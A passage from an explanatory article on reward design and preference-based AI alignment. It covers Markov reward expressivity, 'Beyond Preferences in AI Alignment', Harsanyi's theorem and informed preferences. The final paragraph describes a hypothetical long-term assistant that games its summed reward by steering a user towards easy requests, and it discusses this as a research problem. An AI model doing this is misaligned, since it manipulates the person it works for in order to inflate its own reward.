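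The problem disappears if the state records whether the robot has already vacuumed that day. For language models, the state usually includes the whole conversation, so a reward for the final answer can depend on everything that came before. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also provides efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and tasks that depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example of the last kind is an instruction to remain able to return to the charging dock, whether or not the robot ever goes back.

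### Preferences as the target or as evidence

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of what someone preferred doesn't show how they would judge something new. A person who chose one film over another may have wanted better acting or just a shorter evening. The paper points out that annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves. A reward model trained on their answers therefore learns an approximate standard for assistants. Users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduced copyrighted stories, but that wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should reproduce them.

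The paper therefore proposes aligning each AI system with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A good assistant would help someone think through a hard choice about emigrating without pretending to know the answer, and would refuse to harm others for a user. Where people can't agree on norms, the paper suggests using those they would hypothetically accept, or giving them separate systems if the effects on others are small.

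Defenders of preference-based methods can appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system maximise expected utility, that everyone holds the same beliefs about the world, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights, Y wins in the opening example, but X wins if each of Y's supporters counts for less than 15% as much as each of X's. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that a fair judge should imagine being equally likely to be anyone. Critics reply that incommensurable values violate the theorem's first premise.

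Another defence is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This works for people who are mistaken about the facts or still discovering what they like, but it does not resolve Derek's case if becoming a poet changed what he valued without making him better informed.

A more practical defence is that the alternative uses the same tools. Once people negotiate a norm, developers still have to teach it to a system, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself suggests training assistants on human judgements of good assistance. Human error and over-optimisation would therefore remain. The paper also accepts that a single reward works well enough for bounded tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort.

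The criticism applies more strongly to an assistant that works with someone for years. If such an assistant has a separate reward for each task and tries to maximise the total, it can raise that total by steering the person towards requests that are easy to satisfy. The paper's suggested remedy is an agent that optimises within each task but has no preference about which tasks it receives, though nobody yet knows how to build one at scale.
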